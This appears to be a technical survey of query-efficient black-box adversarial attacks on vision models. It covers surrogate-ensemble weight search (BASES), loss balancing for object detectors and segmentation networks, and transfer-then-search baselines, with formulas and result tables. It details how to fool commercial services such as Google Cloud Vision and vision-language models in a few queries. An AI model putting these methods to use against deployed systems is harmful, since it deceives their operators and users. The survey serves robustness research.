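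A better test of the claim would vary the networks' design and training data separately. One reason to expect limits is that, in the recent transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues, images made on ResNet-50 with plain gradient steps fooled VGG-16 nearly five times as often as they fooled a vision transformer. GFCS might do better because it can reverse or reject a bad step, but it should need more queries as the networks become less alike. Lord and colleagues propose looking for networks on which the attack fails, as a way to find models that have learned to respond differently.

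## 2022: searching over the weights of a surrogate ensemble

Even with several surrogates, a GFCS attacker follows only one at a time. The attacker could instead make a single perturbation that fools them all, as Liu and colleagues did with four networks in 2016. Such ensemble attacks usually weighted every surrogate equally and did not use the target model's response. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method, BASES, that uses this response to adjust the weights.

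An earlier paper, *Consistency Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black Box Adversarial Attacks in Low Dimensional Spaces* (2021), also combines surrogates using a few queries. Its attacker learns a weighted sum of surrogates that imitates the target model. A BASES attacker doesn't need a good imitation, because any weights will do if the resulting image fools the target.

### Two nested loops

Each of the N surrogates has a weight w_i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. In the inner loop, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses by repeated sign steps:

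$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_\delta \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_i(x+\delta)\Big)\right)$$

After ten steps, the attacker has a finished image, x*(w). For a targeted attack with target class t, the loss of surrogate i is the targeted margin loss with a cap κ:

$$L_i(x) = \min\Big(f_{i,t}(x) - \max_{j \neq t} f_{i,j}(x),\; \kappa\Big)$$

(Cai and colleagues reverse the sign and minimise.) Once a surrogate scores the target class above every other class by more than κ, its loss is constant and its weight makes no difference, so the remaining steps only reduce the loss of surrogates that have not reached that margin.

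In the outer loop, the attacker looks for the weights whose finished image gives the highest loss on the target model, L_v:

$$\max_{w}\; L_v\big(x^*(w)\big) \quad \text{with } w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The attacker can't differentiate L_v and uses coordinate search:

1. Give every surrogate the weight 1/N, run the inner loop and query the target model with the result. Stop if the attack succeeds.
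2. Pick a surrogate, either in a fixed order or at random. Make one copy of the weights with that surrogate's weight raised by η and another with it lowered by η. Divide each copy by its sum.
3. Run the inner loop for both copies and query the target model with both images. Stop if either succeeds.
4. Keep the copy with the higher loss and return to step 2.

Suppose four surrogates each have a weight of 0.25, and η is 0.05. Raising the first weight by η gives (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which sums to 1.05. Dividing by 1.05 gives (0.286, 0.238, 0.238, 0.238). Lowering the first weight instead gives (0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which sums to 0.95 and becomes (0.211, 0.263, 0.263, 0.263). If the images made with these two sets of weights have losses of −0.7 and −1.5 on the target model, the attacker keeps the first set. Raising the second weight next would give (0.272, 0.274, 0.227, 0.227).

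Because the inner loop uses only the sign of the weighted gradient, new weights either reverse a pixel value's movement in a given step or leave it unchanged. If the four surrogates' slopes for one pixel value are 3, −1, −1 and −0.8, equal weights give a weighted slope of +0.05, so the value goes up. Raising the first weight might give a slope of +0.19, and the value would still go up by the same step. Lowering it might give −0.11, and the value would go down by a full step. Where all four slopes have the same sign, changing the weights has no effect.

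In the published procedure, the attacker compares the two new images only with each other and moves to the better one, even if both are worse than the current image. Plain SWITCH does the same, but GFCS would reject both.

### Few dimensions, if they are the right ones

The search covers 20 weights that must add up to 1, so it has 19 dimensions. TREMBA searches the latent vector of a trained generator, which has 1,568 dimensions, and the coimage of one ImageNet surrogate has up to 1,000. Cai and colleagues attribute their low query counts mainly to the small search space.

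A small space is useful only if it contains images that fool the target model. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with three surrogates, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. They plot the target model's loss as colour over a triangle, where each corner represents all the weight on one surrogate and each interior point represents a mixture. The plots cover one image with VGG-19 as the target and two with ResNet-34. Some regions of the triangles contain successful attacks and others do not, so a large change in the weights can determine whether an attack works.

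### Weighting losses, scores or probabilities

Cai and colleagues considered three ways to combine the surrogates. The attacker can average their losses, as above, or average their class scores and compute one loss from the result. The third option is to average their probabilities for the target class and take the logarithm:

$$\sum_i w_i L_i(x), \qquad L\Big(\sum_i w_i f_i(x)\Big), \qquad \log \sum_i w_i\, p_{i,t}(x)$$

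When the attacker averages probabilities, it gains little from progress on a surrogate it hasn't yet fooled. Suppose two equally weighted surrogates give the target class probabilities of 90% and 0.1%. Raising the second probability to 1% increases the log of the average by only 0.01. If the attacker averages the log-probabilities instead, the same change increases the average by 1.15.

Averaging the surrogates' scores can hide which class is the target's strongest rival on each surrogate. For example, with fox as the target class, one surrogate might return 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 3 for fox, and another might return 2 for cat, 6 for dog and 3 for fox. Fox is 3 behind on each surrogate, so the average margin loss is −3. But the averaged scores are 4, 4 and 3, which puts fox only 1 behind. When the losses are averaged instead, the attacker lowers the score of the strongest rival on each surrogate,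 which is cat on the first and dog on the second.

In tests on VGG-19 with 20 surrogates, Cai and colleagues found that averaging the surrogates' losses worked at least as well as averaging their scores, which some earlier work had favoured. Averaging losses also works for models that don't return one score per class, such as object detectors, although detectors' losses can differ so much in size that they need balancing first.

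Cross-entropy worked about as well as the margin loss for each surrogate, but the size of the inner steps made more difference. With a perturbation bound of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, ten steps of 1.6 just reach the bound. Cai and colleagues got better results with steps of 4.8, which take a pixel value to the bound in four steps and leave six for corrections.

### Targeted attacks with twenty surrogates

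The main test uses 1,000 images from a NeurIPS 2017 competition, each with a target class. All the networks are from Torchvision, a public library of pretrained models. The attacker has 20 surrogates, an l-infinity bound of 16/255 and at most 50 queries per image, while the competing methods may use up to 500. The table gives the mean number of queries, with the success rate in brackets.

| Method | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
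|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TREMBA | 92 (89.2%) | 70 (90.5%) | 100 (85.1%) |
| GFCS | 101 (89.1%) | 76 (95.2%) | 86 (92.9%) |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | 34.1 (64.7%) | 24.5 (83.8%) | 24.7 (84.3%) |
| BASES | 3.0 (95.9%) | 1.8 (99.4%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |

BASES needs 34 to 48 times fewer queries on average than GFCS and succeeds more often. The means appear to cover only successful attacks, since the figures for Square Attack on DenseNet-121 are consistent only if they do. Counting each failure at the method's own query limit would change the comparison little, with means on VGG-19 of about 5 for BASES and 144 for GFCS.

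The target classes were not unusually easy, since DenseNet-121 gave them an average probability of about 0.0009% before the attack. In a smaller test on 100 images, Cai and colleagues also tried the least likely class for each image. BASES succeeded on 97% of the images, with a mean of 2.2 queries. With the second most likely class as the target, it succeeded on all 100, with a mean of 1.02 queries.

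Untargeted attacks leave little room for comparison because BASES succeeded on more than 99% of images with one or two queries on average, and on over 94% with the first query alone.

Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image. They used 100 images and a tighter bound of 12/255, and counted any change in the top label as a success. BASES succeeded on 91% of images with a mean of 2.9 queries, compared with the 8 queries Huang and Zhang had reported for TREMBA in a similar test. The attack can therefore work when the target's labels and training data are unknown. But the service has many overlapping labels, and replacing the top one with a similar label is much easier than producing a chosen class.

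### What equal weights achieve

The first query in BASES is an ordinary transfer attack that weights the surrogates equally. Against DenseNet-121, this query produced the target class for 75.5% of the images, and the search raised that to 99.4%. VGG-19 was harder, and in a test on 100 images, the first query succeeded on 54% and the full 50 queries on 96%.

The median BASES attack on either network therefore takes one query and involves no search. The search solves about 98% of the remaining images on DenseNet-121 and 91% on VGG-19. For DenseNet-121, the averages imply that images needing the search took only about 4.3 queries each, including the first.

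For comparison, Cai and colleagues submitted the equal-weight image first and, if it failed, continued with Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogates. Against DenseNet-121, Square Attack succeeded within 500 queries on only 33.9% of the images that had failed to transfer, and those successes took a mean of 238 queries. A good starting image is therefore not enough to explain BASES's results. Continuing to use the surrogates after the first query also matters a great deal, at least for targeted attacks with so few queries.

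GFCS also uses surrogates throughout, but it starts from the unaltered image. If it started from the equal-weight image and still needed its usual 76 queries whenever that image failed, its mean query count on DenseNet-121 would drop to about 20. This estimate is rough because the images that fail to transfer are probably harder than average, while starting close to success might save queries. It suggests that equal-weight transfer explains a sizeable part of the gap between GFCS and BASES, but not all of it.

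Transfer matters even more in the comparison with the Simulator Attack, which uses several networks to train a substitute that imitates the target model. The test used TinyImageNet, and BASES had 16 surrogates. For targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, the Simulator Attack took a mean of 1,959 queries and succeeded on 89.8% of images, while BASES took a mean of 1.5 and succeeded on all of them. On two versions of ResNeXt-101, the Simulator Attack took around 2,500 queries and BASES took 2.0. The BASES median was 1 in every case, so the first query was enough for at least half of the images. In the untargeted attacks, the BASES mean was also 1.0. These results mostly show how well an image made on 16 networks transfers, and provide little evidence about searching over the weights.

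### Four, ten or twenty surrogates

Cai and colleagues repeated the targeted attacks with pools of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates, using 100 images for each target model. Larger pools had higher success rates. With 4 surrogates, the attack did poorly at first on all three models, though the search quickly improved its results. BASES succeeded on 98% of the DenseNet-121 images with 10 surrogates, and on every image for both DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 with 20.

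The larger pools also contain closer relatives of the target models. The first four surrogates are VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. The next six include DenseNet-161, a relative of DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNeXt-50. The last ten add another DenseNet and a second relative of VGG-19. The test therefore doesn't show whether an attacker needs many surrogates or one that closely resembles the target. With 20 surrogates drawn from most of the families in Torchvision, an attacker is likely to have a close relative of any ordinary ImageNet classifier. The same can't be assumed for adversarially trained models, which *RobustBlack* (2024) considers.

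Cai and colleagues list the need for a diverse pool of surrogate models as a limitation. ImageNet classifiers are easy to find, but an attacker may not have 20 different networks for a more specialised task.

### New weights, more steps or more tries

It is less clear why the search works. The obvious explanation is that the attacker finds weights that suit the target model. The attacker also runs another ten gradient steps on the surrogates before each new query, which may also help. Simply trying a slightly different image may be enough if the last one only just failed.

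How much the extra steps matter depends on where the inner loop starts. If it always starts from the unaltered image, every submitted image has had ten steps and only the weights differ. If it starts from the last perturbation kept, an image submitted after two full updates has had 30 steps, and one near the end of a 50-query run has had about 250. The published pseudocode allows either, because it sets the inner loop's starting perturbation to zero for the first query but doesn't specify it for later ones. A diagram of the method labels the return to the inner loop "Re-initialize", which is also ambiguous.

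The search hardly changes the weights. Each of the 20 surrogates starts with a weight of 0.05, and Cai and colleagues use a step of 0.005. After normalisation, raising one weight by a step brings it to 0.0547 and lowers the other 19 to 0.0498. The first query and 24 full updates use 49 of the 50 queries, so an attacker who goes through the surrogates in order visits most of them only once. Even after an unsuccessful attack, most weights are within about 10% of their starting values. For the typical DenseNet-121 image that needs the search, the attack succeeds during the second update, when the attacker has adjusted at most two weights.

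Such small weight changes have little immediate effect on the image. If the 20 gradients were independent and equally large, raising one weight by a tenth would reverse the first step for only about 0.7% of pixel values. The difference can grow over the next nine steps, because the attacker computes gradients at slightly different images. Still, these weight changes are much smaller than those in the triangles, where the attacker can shift all the weight from one surrogate to another.

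Other tests also suggest that the exact weights matter little. Cai and colleagues varied the weight step from 0.001 to 0.02 and found that the results changed little. At 0.001, one update changes a weight by only 2%, so the search should be much slower than at 0.02 if success depended on finding the right weights. The order in which the attacker adjusted the surrogates also made almost no difference, even though the target was VGG-19 and the pool contains two related models, whose weights one would expect to matter most.

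In a further control, Cai and colleagues updated all the weights at once using the exact gradient of the target model's loss, which a real score-based attacker couldn't do. The results were similar to those of the one-at-a-time search for all three pool sizes. Cai and colleagues conclude that coordinate search is as good as a full gradient update. That is a fair reading, but the results would also make sense if the choice of weights had little influence, and the control doesn't include a run with fixed weights.

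### Replaying the queries on other networks

The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment on label-only attacks, where the attacker sees no scores and so can't tell which of two failed images came closer to succeeding. Cai and colleagues get around this by running BASES on VGG-19, which the attacker owns, and saving each image it produces. They then submit the saved images to the real target in the same order until one succeeds.

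They tried this on six networks, with 100 images and the usual 20 surrogates. Targeted attacks eventually succeeded on nearly every image for five of them: MobileNet-V2, ResNet-34, ConvNeXt-Base, EfficientNet-B2 and RegNet-x-8. For the sixth, a large vision transformer called ViT-L-16, the first saved image succeeded in 18% of cases, and trying the whole sequence raised this to 63%.

During this attack, the weights are adjusted using only scores from VGG-19, which has little in common architecturally with ViT-L-16. The pool contains one smaller vision transformer, ViT-B-16, but VGG-19's scores give the attacker no particular reason to raise its weight. The success rate on ViT-L-16 still more than tripled. Much of the benefit of a BASES search therefore seems to be available without feedback from the target model, which suggests that extra optimisation or repeated tries account for a good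 deal of it. A score-based attack on ViT-L-16 with the same surrogates would show how much its own feedback adds.

Later results on object detectors also hint at extra optimisation. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) uses the same kind of weight search and reports success rates on the surrogates as well as on the targets. At the tightest bound, with two surrogates and no balancing of the losses, the search raised the success rate from 27.9% to 61.4% on Faster R-CNN and from 91.5% to 99.4% on YOLOv3. Moving weight towards Faster R-CNN could explain the first increase, but it would be expected to lower the success rate on YOLOv3, whereas more gradient steps would help both. The result isn't conclusive, because the best weights may differ from image to image, and an attacker who submits several images has several chances to fool each surrogate.

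A simple control that would settle much of this is to keep all the weights at 1/N, continue the inner loop for ten more steps before each query, and submit the result. If this matched BASES, searching over the weights would be unnecessary. A second control would measure the value of repeated tries by starting every inner loop from the unaltered image and using random weights. Cai and colleagues report neither. Until someone runs them, the low query counts are good evidence that repeatedly attacking a large ensemble works, but weaker evidence that searching over its weights helps.

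The first control could even improve on BASES. If ten steps are too few to fool 20 surrogates thoroughly, an attacker could run 30 or 100 before the first query without adding to the query count. Plain transfer from these surrogates may then succeed more often than the 54% and 75.5% that equal weights achieve on the first query.

### Computation per query

Cai and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over GFCS to using all the surrogates for every query, while GFCS uses one. This difference is also the main difficulty in comparing the two methods. Ten steps on 20 surrogates require 200 gradient computations for each image submitted, whereas GFCS computes one gradient and tests it with one or two queries.

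On a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, preparing one BASES query took about 2.4 seconds with four surrogates, 9.6 with ten and 18 with twenty. With twenty surrogates, an attack on DenseNet-121 takes about 32 seconds at the mean of 1.8 queries, and 15 minutes if it uses all 50. GFCS needs at most 76 gradients for its 76 queries, which would take about 7 seconds at the same speed. The average BASES attack therefore uses about 74 fewer queries than GFCS but 25 more seconds of computation, so it is faster overall only if the target model takes more than about a third of a second per query.

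BASES computes at least four to six times as many surrogate gradients in total per successful image as GFCS does. This is usually a good trade for an attacker who pays for each query or wants to avoid notice, but the comparison does not show that searching over weights uses surrogate gradients more efficiently.

### Were the rivals at their best?

Cai and colleagues gave GFCS the same 20 surrogates and adapted it to the l-infinity bound, using the best of six step lengths. They also compared it with BASES under GFCS's original l2 bound. GFCS did about as well there as in the main test and BASES was again far ahead, so the change of norm doesn't explain the gap.

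The size of the pool might explain some of it. A GFCS attacker with 20 surrogates uses 40 queries to find that every surrogate gradient fails, and another 40 if they all fail again after a successful fallback step. A dozen such rounds would use nearly all of the 500 queries. But 20 surrogates also offer more chances to find a useful gradient, so a larger pool could help or hurt overall. Running GFCS with several pool sizes would have shown which.

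The comparison with TREMBA is less even. Cai and colleagues used its published generators, trained on only four surrogates, because training new ones on 20 networks would have taken a lot of computation. When BASES also used four surrogates, it had a higher success rate at low query counts, but TREMBA reached a higher rate with more queries. TREMBA's attacks also targeted six classes that already had generators, while the other methods targeted the class assigned to each image.

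The limit of 500 queries per image also favours BASES. The main tests in the original GFCS and TREMBA papers allowed at least 10,000, and both methods would succeed on more images with a higher limit, as would Square Attack. Cai and colleagues reasonably chose 500 because many real services restrict how often a user can query them, but the success rates in the table therefore measure only what each method achieves with few queries.

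Cai and colleagues chose BASES's settings on 100 of the 1,000 test images, with VGG-19 as the target, whereas Lord and colleagues tuned on separate images. Tuning on test images may have slightly improved BASES's result on VGG-19, but a few well-chosen settings can't explain a thirtyfold difference in queries, and the lead was even larger on the two networks not used for tuning.

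## 2023: balancing the weights for object detection and segmentation

A BASES attacker can start from equal weights because the surrogates are all ImageNet classifiers, whose losses are similar in size. An object detector, however, returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class label and a confidence score, and different designs compute their training losses differently. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023), Cai and colleagues extend the weight search to detectors and to segmentation networks, which label every pixel. For detectors, they found that the search works much better if the attacker first scales the surrogates' losses to the same size.

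### Losses on different scales

Their two basic surrogates are Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, and its loss has terms for both stages. YOLOv3 predicts boxes and labels in one pass, so its loss has no terms for proposals. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one object, such as a person, and a new label for it, such as "car", and then lowers each surrogate's training loss for the altered list of boxes. In these attacks, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's.

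With equal weights, YOLOv3's gradient then determines almost every step. If that gradient is also 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, and the entries of the two gradients are independent and normally distributed, the sign of the summed gradient would match the sign of Faster R-CNN's gradient for only about 50.5% of pixel values, hardly better than chance. If the gradients were equally large, it would match each surrogate's sign for 75%.

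This is why the equal-weight attack with an l-infinity bound of 10/255 succeeded on 91.5% of images for YOLOv3 but only 27.9% for Faster R-CNN, although the attacker had exact gradients for both. Tripling the bound raised the rate for Faster R-CNN to only 43.4%.

### The balancing formula

Cai and colleagues give each of the N surrogates a weight inversely proportional to its loss:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N\,L_i}$$

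If YOLOv3's loss is 60 and Faster R-CNN's is 1, the sum is 61. YOLOv3 gets a weight of 61/(2 × 60), or about 0.51, and Faster R-CNN gets 61/(2 × 1) = 30.5. Each model then contributes 30.5 to the weighted total. Unlike the weights in BASES, these don't add up to 1, but this doesn't affect a sign step, which depends only on their ratio.

The attacker computes the weights separately for each image and desired output. This takes no queries, because the losses come from the surrogates.

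The formula equalises the surrogates' losses rather than the gradients that the attack follows. If YOLOv3's loss is large because every term in it is large, its gradient is too large by the same factor, and the formula corrects both. But if the perturbation can't change much of the loss, the formula gives YOLOv3 too little weight. Dividing each surrogate's gradient by its length would avoid this. In practice the correction seems reasonable, since balancing raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 27.9% to 71.1% and lowered it on YOLOv3 only from 91.5% to 85.7%.

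### Searching from the balanced weights

As in BASES, the attacker raises or lowers one weight at a time by a fixed step, but the search starts from the balanced weights instead of equal ones. With two surrogates, five queries are enough to test the first image and update each weight once.

A fixed step of 0.1 would change YOLOv3's balanced weight of 0.51 by about 20% but Faster R-CNN's balanced weight of 30.5 by only 0.3%. Multiplying or dividing each weight by the same factor would treat the surrogates more evenly.

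### Balancing against search

Cai and colleagues tested balancing and search separately and together on 500 photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object. An attack succeeds if the target model finds the new label roughly where the original object was. The table gives success rates for a bound of 10/255. RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox and FreeAnchor are convolutional detectors, and DETR uses a transformer.

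| Setting | Images submitted | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 1 | 11.6% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| Search alone | up to 5 | 24.3% | 28.0% | 22.4% | 31.0% | 15.4% |
| Balancing alone | 1 | 30.9% | 33.4% | 27.2% | 36.0% | 12.2% |
| Both | up to 5 | 53.2% | 56.6% | 47.2% | 57.4% | 29.0% |

Balancing alone beats search alone on every target model except DETR, using only one submitted image. Using both is far better than using either alone. On COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, the rates are lower but the pattern is similar. For RetinaNet, the rates are 4.6% with neither, 13.5% with search alone, 16.2% with balancing alone and 31.7% with both.

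Balancing seems mainly to undo the harm that YOLOv3 does to the ensemble. When Cai and colleagues used Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate, the attack succeeded on 31.3% of images against RetinaNet and on an average of 28.7% across the five target models. Without the search, adding YOLOv3 with equal weights cut the average to 9.8%, and balancing the weights brought it back to 27.9%. The second surrogate became useful only when the attacker also ran the search, which raised the average to 48.7%.

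The search raised the success rates on both balanced surrogates, from 71.1% to 86.0% on Faster R-CNN and from 85.7% to 96.9% on YOLOv3. As with BASES, extra gradient steps or repeated tries may explain part of that increase. The unbalanced runs also suggest this, because the search more than doubled the success rate on every target model even though two modest weight updates can't correct a sixtyfold difference in the losses. Cai and colleagues again report no control with fixed weights.

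More surrogates also helped. With balancing, search and five surrogates, the attack succeeded on 68.9% of images for RetinaNet and 53.2% for DETR. The gain was larger on DETR, where the success rate with two surrogates was 29.0%.

The low success rates on DETR with two surrogates may partly reflect the choice of surrogates, because Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 are both convolutional. At a bound of 20/255, replacing YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR, which is related to DETR, raised the success rate on DETR from 48.0% to 56.0%. This pair was also badly unbalanced at equal weights, with success rates of 69.5% on Deformable DETR and 8.5% on Faster R-CNN, so the imbalance is not specific to YOLOv3.

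### The context-aware attack

The main competing method in these tests comes from *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021). Its attacker also changes other objects so that the scene fits the new label. For example, to make a detector label a bird as a table, the attacker might also make it label a second bird as a chair. Each new query adds another of these helper objects. The attacker uses the target model's answer only to decide when to stop, not to adjust the surrogates' weights.

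At a bound of 10/255, the context-aware attack succeeded on 22.6% of images for RetinaNet and 20.2% for DETR, compared with 53.2% and 29.0% for balancing and search together. Its average success rate over the five target models was 27.2%, about the same as for balancing alone with one image. The 2023 tests allowed five queries to be comparable with the context-aware attack, which used two to six in its original tests.

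Part of the difference probably comes from how well each method optimised its images. The 2023 comparison repeats the success rates published in 2021, where the plain attack without helper objects succeeded on only 40.0% of images for Faster R-CNN and 53.8% for YOLOv3. That attack gave Faster R-CNN four times the weight of YOLOv3, a ratio between the equal and balanced weights of 2023. If only the weights differed, its success rate on YOLOv3 should also have been between the 2023 rates of 91.5% and 85.7%. It was more than 30 percentage points lower, so something else about the attack must have been weaker.

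The 2021 tests also suggest how much an attack can gain from several different tries with fixed weights. Adding helper objects with random labels and positions raised the success rate on RetinaNet from 13.8% to 19.4%, while choosing them to fit the scene raised it to 22.6%. Some of the benefit of the 2023 search could likewise come from submitting several different images.

### Making objects disappear

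Unbalanced weights matter less when the attacker's goal is easier. In the supplement to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, the attacker tries to make detectors miss stop signs and uses the target model's confidence in the sign as feedback. With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and no balancing, the first image succeeded against RetinaNet for 27% of photographs, and the search raised this to 81%. With five surrogates, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of images for all three target models, using about two queries on average. The perturbation bound was 16/255 and the limit was 50 queries, both higher than in the relabelling tests.

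Cai and colleagues also used their balanced search to hide objects from a detector called ATSS. The attack lowered the detector's mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the predicted boxes and labels match the true ones, from 0.54 to 0.00 within 10 queries. Among earlier query-based attacks, PRFA had lowered mAP to 0.20 with 3,500 queries, and GARSDC had lowered it to 0.04 with 1,837.

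### Segmentation

Balancing matters less for segmentation because the surrogates' losses are already similar. All the surrogates in the main tests use cross-entropy loss and the same backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image), ResNet-50. The shared loss function probably matters more than the shared backbone, since it puts the values on a common scale even when the networks differ. If two surrogates had losses of 2.0 and 2.5, the formula would give them weights of 1.125 and 0.9, which are close to equal.

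The targeted test uses street scenes from Cityscapes. The attacker takes the region with the most common label, often road or building, and tries to change its label to one that the network considers very unlikely there. The table gives the share of pixels in the region that receive the new label, with a bound of 8/255. The target models are PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each with a ResNet-50 or larger ResNet-101 backbone.

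| Surrogates | Queries for the search | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 52.2% | 12.3% | 48.0% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 20 | 84.0% | 51.8% | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 52.2% | 23.9% | 51.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 20 | 92.9% | 69.1% | 89.0% | 69.7% |

Adding three surrogates without a search barely helped against the networks with a ResNet-50 backbone. The search helped against all four networks, and it helped most against the two whose backbones differed from those of the surrogates.

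The search had less room to improve untargeted attacks. The measure here is mean intersection over union, the average overlap between predicted and true regions. A lower score is better for the attacker. On PSPNet with ResNet-101, the score was 78.3% for unaltered images, 4.9% after a transfer attack from six surrogates and 1.6% after the search.

In a test on Pascal VOC, the choice of surrogate backbone made more difference than the weight search. Six surrogates with ResNet-50 backbones lowered the overlap to 24.3% without the search and 18.1% after 20 queries of it. When Cai and colleagues used ResNet-101 backbones against the same kind of target, the overlap fell to 12.5% without the search and 4.0% with it.

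Cai and colleagues also combined two detectors and two segmentation networks in one ensemble. Images made only for detectors did not fool the segmentation network, and vice versa. With the combined ensemble and a bound of 10/255, a single image could attack both kinds of network, with success rates of 60% to 70% on each. Balancing should be useful in such a mixture even if the losses within each task are similar, because the two tasks use different measures of error.

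### Newer detectors and vision-language models

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2023 method on COCO and found no benefit from more queries. With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, the attack lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 23.6% with one query and 22.6% with ten. For YOLOv3, the drop was 19.7% in both cases. This result is weak evidence against the search because both target models were also surrogates, so the first image already used their exact gradients. mAP also covers every object in the picture, while the attack is designed to relabel only one.

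To test transfer, Nguyen and colleagues attacked RetinaNet and submitted the resulting images unchanged to other detectors. Using four surrogates instead of two increased the drop in mAP from 16.6% to 25.5% for DETR, but only from 4.1% to 6.1% for a version of Grounding DINO, a newer detector trained on both images and text. Random noise lowered Grounding DINO's mAP by 2.5%. An attack that searched with Grounding DINO's own feedback might do better.

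*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) attacks vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It sets the surrogates' weights with a formula instead of a search, based partly on the target's answers, which take 121 queries per image to gather. Removing the weighting lowered the success rate by 13 to 14 percentage points on three commercial models, but the formula also depends on the surrogates' design, so the drop doesn't show how much the target's answers contribute. When a different, openly available model supplied the answers for the whole attack, the success rate was only 4 to 6 points lower, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on feedback from the target.

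## 2023 to 2026: comparisons made by other research groups

Most of the evidence that simple methods are enough comes from the groups that proposed them. Four later comparisons by other groups provide a partial check. One includes GFCS and another includes BASES. The other two include neither but test similar methods, such as an ordinary transfer attack followed by a random search.

### Transfer first, then Square Attack

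In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for surveys in computer security), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks by what each assumes the attacker has. They object that new attacks are often compared with older ones that work from less information. They cite Tashiro and colleagues' comparison of ODS-RGF, which used four surrogates, with Square Attack, which used none.

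Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with the same surrogates in the simplest way they could, and called the result Hybrid-Square. The attacker makes adversarial examples on the surrogates, submits them to the target model, and runs Square Attack only on the images whose adversarial examples fail to transfer.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
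| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

The setup follows Tashiro and colleagues, who attacked a ResNet-50 on 300 images. The figures appear to be for targeted attacks with an l-infinity bound of 0.05 (about 13/255), because Tashiro and colleagues' untargeted means under that bound were far lower and their l2 results don't match.

Hybrid-Square thus needs about a tenth of the queries of a prior-guided estimator, without any new algorithm. But the transfer step must account for nearly all of the saving. If Square Attack still takes 2,317 queries on each image that fails to transfer, a mean of 117 implies that about 95% of images succeeded on the first query. With the same start, and 1,242 queries for each of the remaining 5%, ODS-RGF would average about 63. The test shows the value of submitting a transferred image first, but it doesn't show that Square Attack is the better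 search afterwards.

A transfer rate of 95% is also surprisingly high for targeted attacks made on four networks. Cai and colleagues' first image succeeded far less often, even with twenty networks and a larger bound. Perhaps Square Attack started from the failed images, which are often close to success, and so needed far fewer than 2,317 queries.

The figure of 117 deserves some caution, because the attacker may have had the target's exact gradients. The appendix that describes the transfer step lists ResNet-50 among the surrogates, along with DenseNet-121, Inception-v4 and VGG-16. If Suya and colleagues also kept Tashiro and colleagues' target model, ResNet-50, then the target was one of the surrogates. The appendix states that surrogates and targets don't overlap, but its list of targets doesn't include ResNet-50, so that statement may not cover this test. Suya and colleagues may instead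 have used Tashiro and colleagues' four surrogates here, which would remove the problem.

By contrast, transfer followed by Square Attack did much worse than BASES in Cai and colleagues' own test, mainly because they stopped at 500 queries. Square Attack alone typically needs thousands of queries for a targeted attack, so most images that failed to transfer counted as failures. With a higher limit, the success rate would probably have approached 100%, but at 2,317 queries for each image that failed to transfer, the mean query count would have been in the hundreds.

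The two papers also compare the combination with different methods, so their results can both be right. ODS-RGF starts from the unaltered image, so starting from a good transferred image gives the combination a large advantage over it. BASES also starts from a transferred image and then keeps using the surrogates.

Suya and colleagues also report that success on the target model can keep rising long after an attack has fooled all the surrogates, which matters for BASES. They ran targeted transfer attacks against DenseNet-201 for much longer than usual, with a bound of 16/255. The success rate of one method, which combines momentum with random changes to the input, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

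This makes it more plausible that extra gradient steps explain part of what the BASES search achieves, but it isn't proof, because the step sizes differ. Suya and colleagues normally set the step for targeted attacks to a fortieth of the bound, so an image from an early step hasn't reached the bound yet, while a BASES attacker can reach it in four steps.

### A surrogate's loss as a first guess

In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) propose a more elaborate rival attack called P-BO. They argue that a surrogate's gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image and can be misleading, while its loss gives rough information about the whole permitted region. Cheng also led the 2019 paper on P-RGF.

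P-BO corrects this map as the queries come in. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from a few measured values and also estimates its own uncertainty σ. With f′ as the surrogate's loss, the predicted loss on the target model is

$$\mu(x) = \lambda f'(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\left(\mathbf{y} - \lambda \mathbf{y}'\right)$$

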